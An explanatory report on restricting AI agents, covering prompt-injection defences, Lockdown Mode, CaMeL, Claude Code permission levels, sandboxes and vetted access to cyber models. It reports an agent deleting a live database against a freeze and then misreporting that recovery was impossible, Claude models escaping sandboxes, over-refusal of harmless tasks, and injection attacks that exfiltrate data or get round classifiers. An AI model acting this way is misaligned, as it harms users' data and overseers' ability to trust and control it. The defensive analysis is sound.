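A long cyberattack takes far more tokens than a careful reply to a distressed user. A complete attack on The Last Ones required 30 million tokens, and 16,000 tokens of reasoning is about 0.05% of that. A developer could therefore let a model think at length before every reply to a distressed user and still stop it long before it finished a long attack. Reducing the reasoning before each reply to save money or time is dangerous because it could make the model miss signs of harm and would barely slow an attacker.

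A long agent task is harder to protect in this way because reasoning and actions share one budget. An agent that checks whether its next action is safe has fewer tokens left to finish the job, and if training rewards only finished jobs, it may learn to skip the check. Exempting reasoning from the cap would remove that incentive, but it would also let an attacker's agent plan each move with no limit on its reasoning.

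Developers could also train models to behave safely within whatever limit they set. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that gives a small model a target of up to 4,000 reasoning tokens for each request. The training rewards safe answers, as judged by another model, and penalises reasoning that misses the target length. The model is therefore trained to answer safely after very short reasoning as well as long reasoning.

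## Taking tools away: Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT and defences against hidden instructions

A token budget does little to stop an agent from leaking a private file, because sending one email takes very few tokens. Removing the agent's ability to send the file is a more direct protection. OpenAI took this approach in February 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting meant to limit the damage from prompt injection.

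Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels. The agent can browse the web, read the user's email and send messages. One hotel's page contains a line in white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to email the user's latest bank statement to a certain address. The user never sees the line, but the agent reads it and may obey it, because a language model receives the user's request and the page as one stretch of text and has no formal way to tell instructions from information.

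The theft needs three things at once: text from a stranger, access to something private and a way to send it out. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* credits Simon Willison with naming this combination. If the agent can't send anything, the hidden line may still fool it, but the bank statement stays where it is. The agent also can't send the statement if it can't open the user's email.

### Choosing which ability to remove

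Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent that works unsupervised should have at most two of these abilities:

- processing untrusted material
- reaching private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should provide another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

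Meta's main example is an email assistant that summarises new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. It has all three abilities, so a hidden instruction in a spam message could make it forward the inbox to a stranger. The developer can remove any one of these abilities.

| Ability removed | What this protects | What work ends |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from strangers | Hidden text from unknown senders never reaches the agent | Summaries of messages from anyone outside a trusted list, and replies to them |
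| Access to the real inbox | A fooled agent has nothing private to leak | Nearly everything an email assistant is for |
| Sending freely | The agent can't forward mail to an attacker | Unattended replies to people outside a trusted list, since the user must approve those drafts |

The last option is probably the least inconvenient for most people, because the assistant still reads everything and drafts every reply, and the user only has to check some of the drafts. A salesperson who hears from strangers all day would get little use from an assistant that ignores them. Trusting known senders also leaves some risk, because a friend may forward a stranger's message.

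Other agents need different restrictions. Meta suggests that a web research assistant should keep access to the open web but run in a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent with access to a company's live systems should read only material from known authors. An agent's abilities can also change partway through a task. For example, it can research on the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

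Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or the milder effects of prompt injection, such as a false statement in a summary.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode mainly removes ChatGPT's ability to communicate with the outside world. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a setting for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most people don't need it. OpenAI first offered it only in the versions of ChatGPT for large companies, education and healthcare. On 4 June, it began extending the setting to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

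The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what changes.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only, which may be out of date or missing |
| Deep research, which writes long reports from web sources | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user | Off |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Files | No downloads for data analysis, but users can still upload their own |
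| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but can still generate them |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |

Saved copies matter because loading a live page sends a request to someone else's server, and that request could carry private data. In the hotel example, ChatGPT might still read the hidden line in a saved copy of the page, but it would have no live connection for sending the bank statement. The user would lose up-to-date prices and could not have ChatGPT make the booking.

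The hidden line could still distort the hotel comparison. OpenAI warns that instructions in a saved page or an uploaded file can cause a wrong answer, and that data may leak through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features. Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, the user's ability to share a conversation, or network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Developers control Codex's network access separately and can restrict it to a list of approved sites. Coding agents often read material that strangers wrote, so this is a considerable gap for a developer who assumes that Lockdown Mode covers every OpenAI product.

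In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators decide which apps remain available, so the protection depends partly on how carefully they choose. OpenAI advises them to avoid untrusted apps and not to let even trusted apps make changes that outsiders might see. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, though it gives ChatGPT access to more private data that could leak.

OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning that they apply however the model responds to a particular text, but they still rely on the surrounding software working as intended. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security firm Check Point Research had found a way around Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

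Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page includes figures for how many attacks Lockdown Mode stops or how much useful work it prevents. The best evidence comes from experiments with similar limits.

### AgentDojo and the cost of fewer tools

Many of these experiments use the test from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel accounts, such as summarising a day's appointments or paying a bill. Another 629 cases each combine one of these tasks with an attacker's goal hidden in material the agent reads. Ordinary software then checks the accounts to see whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded, because a language model acting as judge might be misled by the same hidden text.

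Without any defence, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in roughly half of the cases. Debenedetti and colleagues then had the model list the tools it needed before it read any untrusted material, and removed the rest. Attacks then succeeded 7.5% of the time, and the agent completed 56% of its tasks under attack, up from 50%. The filter did little harm to the agent's usefulness because many tasks only require reading, while the attacks usually require sending or changing something.

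The filter can't help when the task and the attack need the same tools, as they do in 17% of the cases. An agent given a tool to pay a bill, for instance, could also use it to pay an attacker. If all the attacks that still succeeded were in that group, the success rate there was about 44%, not much lower than with no defence.

It also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email from Alice, the agent has to read the email, which is untrusted text, before it can choose its tools.

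In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested stricter limits. A language model turns the user's request into a plan before the agent reads anything else. The plan lists the permitted tools, some of the details they may use (such as an email's recipient) and sometimes the order of steps. Ordinary code then checks each action against the plan. Shavit applied these checks to recorded runs of an older GPT-4o agent, in which 45.7% of attacks had succeeded.

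| Limit | Attacks that still succeed | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's tool filter | 6.5% | No loss of completed tasks |
| Full plan: tools, details and order | 3.3% | 40% |
| Tools and details only, with free reading of the user's own data | 4.3% | 27.6% |
| The same, with a reasoning model reviewing flagged actions | About the same | 21.1% |

The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, and the rules about order disrupted ordinary work the most. Letting the agent read the user's own mail, calendar and files without checks removed many false alarms without making harmful actions more likely to succeed, because reading does no harm until the agent sends or changes something. When Shavit also exempted loading web pages, security got worse, which supports OpenAI's decision to allow only saved pages in Lockdown Mode.

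Shavit also reports that the version with free reading blocks only 8.8% of harmless tasks, but comparing that figure with the 4.3% attack rate makes the trade-off look better than it is. The attack rate counts an attack as stopped even if the code only flags it for review. By the same standard, this version interrupts 27.6% of harmless tasks. The reviewing model released some of the harmless actions and none of the harmful ones, adding about 3.6 seconds per flagged action.

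The stricter plans stop only a few more attacks in every hundred than AgentDojo's simple filter does. This comparison is approximate because a live agent might find another way to finish an interrupted task or carry out an attack.

### Changing permissions during a task

Removing a tool is the bluntest way to limit it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, points out that developers can also limit when the agent uses a tool, what inputs it gives the tool, how much data it gets back and what it passes on to other agents. For example, an email tool that can write only to Alice is much safer than an unrestricted one and still lets the agent answer her.

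*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses such limits to handle tasks like Alice's to-do list. A language model writes an initial set of permissions from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program checks each proposal using formal logic. A change that only narrows what the agent may do takes effect at once, but someone has to approve any change that would allow something new.

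In this example, the agent starts with permission only to find Alice's email. To follow the list, it must summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so it needs approval for three more tools, which read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post the message. If a hidden instruction later leads the language model to propose emailing a stranger, that proposal needs approval too.

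On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent remained about as useful. Only 6% of the permission changes needed approval. The protection depends partly on whoever gives that approval, because a user who approves every request could also grant the permission an attacker wants.

### CaMeL: controlling where data may go

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and nine colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the agent's tools but restricts how untrusted data can affect their use. A planning model sees the user's request but not the untrusted data, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and can check before each action whether that action is allowed to use the data.

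For the hotel comparison, the planning model might write a program that fetches three pages, has the second model extract the prices, and shows the user the results. The second model would read the hidden line, but the program would have no step that sends email, and text on the page could not add one. If the user also asked the agent to email the comparison to a colleague, a data rule could stop the agent from including anything from the user's bank statements.

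*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a larger drop in task performance when they divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran CaMeL on each one. Dividing the tools barely changed how many tasks the models completed, so most of the loss in the table comes from CaMeL.

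| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | Attacks that succeed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

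With CaMeL, GPT-4.1 failed about half of the tasks it could otherwise complete, while GPT-5.5 failed about 15%. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data, so the agent couldn't add a step if a result showed it needed one. Stronger models are generally better at anticipating such cases, but not always. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 5 percentage points and Fable 5's by about 21.

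The few remaining attacks succeeded when one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped all of them by also keeping instructions and data separate between agents. This further reduced the share of tasks completed, to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for GPT-4.1. They ran every version without CaMeL's data rules, which could prevent more leaks but might also block more useful work.

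Fable 5's results also allow a rough comparison between CaMeL and refusals. The model refused many of the harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it. Across all 97 tasks, it completed 69.1% without CaMeL. If the refused tasks were no harder than the others, refusals lowered the completion rate by about 22 percentage points and CaMeL by about 7.

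Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect in this way. A tool called "send email" has an obvious purpose, but a mouse click can do almost anything, depending on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write programs with branches for situations the agent might encounter. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It prevents hidden text from adding new actions, but misleading content can still steer the agent towards a harmful branch of the existing plan.

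### Why a limit outside the model gives a firmer guarantee

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the table without CaMeL. In a small live trial, Shavit also found that a current agent withstood the old attacks with no added defence. For these models, the limits added no protection in the tests, and GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks with them, which seems a good reason to rely on training instead.

However, fixed attacks are a poor measure of what a persistent attacker can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

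Even the lowest rate matters when an attacker can reach many people. If 100,000 agents read the same hidden text and 0.5% of them follow it, 500 users lose data. Training a model to resist hidden instructions reduces that percentage, but nobody can test every text an attacker might write. A working block on outgoing connections stops every leak through that route, whatever the agent has read. Testers can also check the block by trying to connect.

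The block also doesn't depend on which model is running. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 showed that a fallback can pass a task to a model that is easier to fool. A limit in the surrounding software would still apply after the switch. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that controls on what agents may do should hold even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

The guarantee covers only the routes that the limit closes. Lockdown Mode doesn't stop the hidden line from spoiling the hotel comparison, but a model that ignores the line will still give an honest comparison. Training also gives some protection when the software has a flaw like the one Check Point found, or when the task requires the tool an attacker wants to use.

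### What happens when users switch the limits off

People tend to turn off safeguards that get in their way, and OpenAI lets anyone with a personal account turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat from a menu. The chats where people do this are probably riskier than average because they need live web pages or connected apps. A user who turns off Lockdown Mode in one chat in ten may therefore lose more than a tenth of its protection.

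Organisations can largely prevent this. An administrator can assign employees to a role with Lockdown Mode, and only a workspace owner can remove them from it. Employees who find it too restrictive may still turn to a personal account or another company's product, which the organisation does not control.

For personal users, making an exception to Lockdown Mode for one chat is often reasonable, and much safer than turning it off everywhere. Meta's rule can help them decide. Someone comparing hotels needs live prices but doesn't need to give ChatGPT access to their email, so they can leave the email app disconnected and allow live browsing. They should also check what ChatGPT remembers about them, because Lockdown Mode leaves memory on and the chat may contain more private information than they expect.

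Approval requests have a similar weakness because, as Meta notes, users may confirm a warning without reading it. Fewer requests should help, so Progent's 6% matters as well as its low attack rate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly blocked actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Users would probably tolerate AgentDojo's simple filter, which they would rarely notice, for much longer than a system that interrupts 40% of their harmless tasks.

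## Limiting what an agent may do alone: Replit's deleted database and Claude Code's permissions

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. No attacker had planted instructions for the agent. Replit's customers describe the software they want in ordinary language, and the agent writes and runs it. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was posting about the tool as he tried it out.

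Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", a rule against any change to live systems. Lemkin had repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters, according to his company, SaaStr. The agent queried the database, got an empty result, and ran commands that deleted the live data. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

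When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had acted without permission and had panicked. It also told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduced. The agent's explanation of its motives is no more trustworthy than its advice on recovery. A language model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, and they may not match what led to the commands.

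Lemkin got his data back, but the lasting damage would have been much worse if he had believed the agent and given up, or if no earlier copy had existed. He told Fortune that knowing more about AI would not have prevented the deletion, but that with that knowledge he would have challenged the agent's claim about it.

### Telling an agent not to act and removing its power to act

SaaStr's account identifies the agent's direct access to live data as the biggest problem. Lemkin's team had never imagined that the development and live versions of the app shared a database. The freeze was therefore only a request, which the agent could still violate. Instructing an agent not to do something makes it less likely to do it, and repeating the instruction may help a little more, but neither prevents it. If the agent's login allows only reading, the database software rejects a delete command regardless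 of what the agent has misunderstood.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within days.

| Change | Likely effect in Lemkin's case | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live databases | The agent would have deleted only test data | Two databases to keep in step |
| Better rollback to earlier versions | Lemkin could have restored the data sooner | Anything newer than the saved version may be lost |
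| Planning-only mode | The agent could have discussed the app but not changed it | No building until the user leaves the mode |

Separate databases and planning-only mode both prevent the agent from deleting live data. Rollback still allows deletion but reduces the damage, including damage from mistakes that nobody thought to block.

Planning-only mode is the closest of the three to refusal. It would have protected the database during the freeze, when Lemkin wanted no changes anyway. If it were always on, it would keep a coding agent from building anything. Separate databases would have protected the live data just as well and let the agent keep working.

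The agent sometimes needs live data, for instance to find out why a customer's order has disappeared. Replit now gives it an up-to-date, read-only copy, though very recent changes can take a moment to appear. The agent can look up the order but can't delete it. It could still leak what it reads, and removing its outside connections addresses that problem.

Some users prefer the old arrangement. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds the separation annoying when an app changes quickly. One reply suggests pointing the live app at the test database. Another describes having the agent write a script that copies test data into the live database. Both workarounds make work easier but could let a mistake in testing reach customers again.

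### From read-only to fully automatic

Developers can give an agent more or less freedom depending on the task. The table lists the settings in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, along with Replit's planning-only mode, starting with the most restrictive.

| Level | What the agent may do alone | When the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | Discuss the work and propose changes | Before any work begins |
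| Read-only, with requests | Open and search files | Before each edit and nearly every command |
| Sandbox | Run commands and change files inside set limits | When the agent needs something outside the limits |
| Automatic approval | Take any action that a safety classifier allows | After repeated blocks, or when the agent asks |
| No checks | Anything the user's own account can do | Only if the user interrupts |

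Anthropic launched Claude Code with the read-only level as its default. Anthropic's *How we approach security* explains that users can approve an action once or allow it automatically from then on. Automatic approval saves time, but a broad permission can remove most of the protection. For example, permission to run any Python program also covers one that deletes files.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that automatic approval, or "auto mode", lets the agent read and search files without a check, because these actions change nothing. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, since programmers can review the edits and usually undo them. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). Auto mode also suspends standing permissions broad enough to let the agent run any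 code.

The levels can also apply to particular folders or systems. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has three settings for a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. With the last setting, an agent can add a report to a folder of contracts but can't delete the contracts. It may still be able to overwrite a contract's text, so backups are worth keeping.

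### Why people approve dangerous commands

OpenAI estimated that asking for confirmation removed most of the risk from Operator's mistakes. But Operator asked before actions most people can judge, such as purchases and emails, whereas Claude Code asks about technical commands and may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Users approved about 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Careful reviewers could also have a high approval rate. If only one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

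An experiment gives much stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and had them use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were taking part in a study but not what it measured, and approving the request did no harm. Anthropic then ran the same commands past auto mode. The published totals give this breakdown:

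| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If the testers had also checked everything that auto mode allowed, the total would have risen only to 89.6%.

The participants were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Lemkin did. A programmer who knows that a command will run on a customer's database might look more carefully. But people who know they are in a study may pay more attention than they would at work. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers catch mistakes in practice, but it shows that a request for approval can provide very little protection.

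More requests can make this worse because people have limited time and attention. Someone with ten minutes a day for approvals can give 20 requests 30 seconds each, or 200 requests three seconds each. Most requests are harmless, so approving without reading nearly always turns out well and soon becomes a habit. In the experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may instead be because people who click quickly are likely to see more requests.

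Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. In many of those cases, the user probably just wanted a different design. Still, plans arrive less often and are easier to judge than a string of technical commands, so a user may be more likely to notice "delete the old customer table" in a plan than the same deletion among 60 routine commands.

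### How habits change with experience

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they let it do more without asking. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026). According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the tool hundreds of times did so in more than 40%. Part of the rise may come from people adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they learn the product.

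Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That can be a better use of their attention. If an agent starts rewriting the wrong part of a program, the user can stop it after a minute and lose little work.

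Interrupting works much less well against a single destructive command, because a database can carry it out almost at once. Lemkin would have needed to stop the agent before the deletion ran. Anthropic also warns that users need technical knowledge to notice when an agent is going wrong, and that noticing problems becomes harder as models write more complicated commands or several agents work together.

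Many people go further and switch the checks off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with no permission checks, and that 62% of users have at some point turned off the checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. A strict default therefore protects fewer people than it appears to, as with Lockdown Mode. Someone who would otherwise turn off every check may be safer with a looser setting that they keep on.

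### What a sandbox stops

A sandbox reduces the number of decisions people have to make. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one for Claude Code that lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program the agent starts.

A sandbox needs to limit both internet access and file access. An agent with unrestricted internet access could send out a password file it can read. If the agent can change any file on the computer, it might alter the settings that restrict its connections.

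Anthropic later reported that Claude Code made 84% fewer permission requests with the sandbox. Someone who used to see 100 requests a day would see about 16, and could spend six times as long on each without spending more time overall. The sandbox is one of the few restrictions that can make an agent more useful, because the agent can work for longer without stopping. The 84% figure measures only interruptions, so it doesn't show how much damage the sandbox prevented.

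A sandbox also works when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent the employee's cloud login details to an outside address. Requiring the employee's approval offers little protection here, because the employee believed the task was legitimate. Blocking unknown addresses would have stopped the transfer, as would keeping the login details where the agent couldn't read them.

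### What a sandbox leaves

A sandbox doesn't prevent harm an agent can do with the access it has been given. If Lemkin had run Replit's agent in a sandbox that allowed connections to the live database, the agent could still have deleted the data. A sandboxed agent can also damage files in its working folder. Programmers can usually recover these files from version control, which stores past versions, but they may lose any changes they haven't saved there.

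An agent can also leak files through an approved connection. Claude Cowork had to connect to Anthropic's servers to work. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files through that connection to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox checked that the address was on the approved list, but not whose account would receive the files. Anthropic then restricted the connection to requests that carry the session's own credentials.

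An approved website that lets people publish text can also receive stolen text. This kind of gap is easy to overlook because a short list of approved addresses looks safe. The developer has to consider everything the agent could do at each address and, in Replit's case, with each database login.

Sandboxes may also have flaws, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the newer model does this less.

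Stronger isolation protects the rest of the computer from an agent, but it can also make the agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access only to the folders the user has shared. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the part that decides what to do next outside the virtual machine and kept the code it runs inside, so Claude could still help the user fix the problem. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

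### How often automatic approval is wrong

Auto mode is useful where a sandbox would block too much, for example when an agent has to work with a company's shared systems. A fast classifier checks each action and errs on the side of blocking it. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about it before deciding whether to allow it. Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't get a bad action approved.

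Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. If an agent takes 500 harmless actions in a day, the fast check alone would block about 42 of them, and the full system about two. Anthropic gave up some safety to avoid constant interruptions, which might have led people to turn the system off.

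The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it provides little information about mistakes nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat that request as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Lemkin's case should have been easier in this respect, because his instructions plainly forbade any change. But the classifier misses some dangerous actions, so it might not have stopped the deletion.

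Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic changed the classifier in response, and the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to be hard to catch, so these rates don't measure how often auto mode fails in everyday use.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A false alarm is therefore much less disruptive than a refusal that ends an overnight job.

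In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped Claude and asked the user what to do. In another case, auto mode blocked commands that would have shut down model training on hundreds of chips. These examples show that the system can prevent serious damage, but Anthropic chose which successes to publish.

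Research on AI control studies how to use a strong model safely even if it might work against its developer. This research suggests that having trusted models or people check the model's work can improve safety but make the model somewhat less useful.

### Lost time and prevented damage

The experiment with paid testers allows a rough comparison between time spent on approvals and time spent on repairs. Suppose a programmer spends ten minutes a day on approvals, or about 37 hours over 220 working days, and that once a year the agent attempts something that would take 100 hours to repair. Except for the experiment's catch rates, the figures below are invented.

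| Arrangement | Hours spent on approvals | Expected hours of repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| User approves each action | 37 | 86 | 123 |
| Automatic approval | Almost 0 | 11 | About 11 |

In this example, asking the user takes more time than it saves. The time saved would equal the time spent only if the mistake took about 270 hours to repair. Automatic approval does much better for either size of mistake, though the table leaves out the time the agent spends working around false alarms.

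A much larger possible loss changes the decision. If the agent could destroy a company's only copy of its customer records, and that would mean a loss of 10,000 hours, automatic approval would still leave an expected loss of 1,100 hours. Keeping a backup, giving the agent a read-only login, or carefully reviewing the few commands that touch the records would each take far less time than that. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People are more likely to do this well if they haven't already approved 60 harmless commands that day.

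Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. This is consistent with a gain in productivity but doesn't establish its size, because the people who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive or more enthusiastic about AI, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

The evidence on damage in real use has a similar weakness. Anthropic used a model to check flagged sessions from May and June 2026 for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The model found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had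 flagged. If those systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, the rate of detected harm across all sessions would be the same in both groups.

A better study would randomly assign comparable projects to different permission levels, then record the work completed, the damage done, the time spent on repairs and how often people turned the limits off. Serious accidents are probably rare, so the study would need a very large number of sessions or a realistic test environment where agents can destroy data without hurting anyone. Nobody seems to have published a reliable rate of serious accidents per session for any of these levels. Anthropic, which supplied nearly all the figures on Claude Code, also has a commercial interest in people letting its agents work for longer.

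## Reserving a capability for some users: GPT-5.6-Cyber and Grok's image editor

Claude Code's users mostly decide for themselves how much freedom to give an agent, but a developer can also reserve a capability for some users. In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to security professionals whose identity and work it had checked, while its standard model continued to refuse nearly all advanced hacking requests. In January 2026, the social network X began requiring a paid subscription, and nothing else, to generate images with its chatbot, Grok, after users had made sexualised images of real people on a huge scale.

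### What the 95% measures

An honest security tester and an intruder may send the same request. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, this ambiguity is why restrictions on hacking requests have tended to hinder people working in good faith. Vetting users lets the developer consider who sent a request as well as how it is worded.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two levels of vetted access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. To compare them, OpenAI wrote requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. It counted how often each model did what the user asked.

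| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

In one published example, a user asks for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts a browser's saved cookies. The program could help a security tester show a client what an intruder could reach from an employee's laptop, or help a thief take over accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, and the other three refused.

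The test measures whether a model complies with a request, not whether its answer works. It covers only the riskiest kind of security work, so the 1.5% does not mean that Sol refuses to help an administrator review code. The test also counts every completed request as a success, even though a good tool for professionals might still refuse a few.

Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards that screen requests to Sol, but this raises the completion rate by only half a percentage point. Nearly all of Sol's refusals on the test must therefore come from the model's own training. The test leaves out the work OpenAI recommends Blue for, such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Blue is probably much more useful there.

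OpenAI's tests of skill gave mixed results. On the ExploitGym test, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits. It was worse at finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. On ExploitBench, which leaves more of the software's defences switched on, Sol with Blue access did best within the usual limit of 300 turns, though GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed the gap when both had 600.

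The public model is therefore about as skilled as the reserved one and differs mainly in which requests it refuses. Anyone who gets past Sol's refusals gains most of the capability that a vetted professional has. Getting past refusals is less useful with Anthropic's fallback to Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 is much worse at building exploits even when it doesn't refuse.

### Who gets access, and how OpenAI checks

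OpenAI sets out the current levels on its help pages.

| Level | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | General models with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models, though not on GPT-6 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models including Astra |
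| Red with separate approval | Organisations that OpenAI selects | GPT-6 Cyber |

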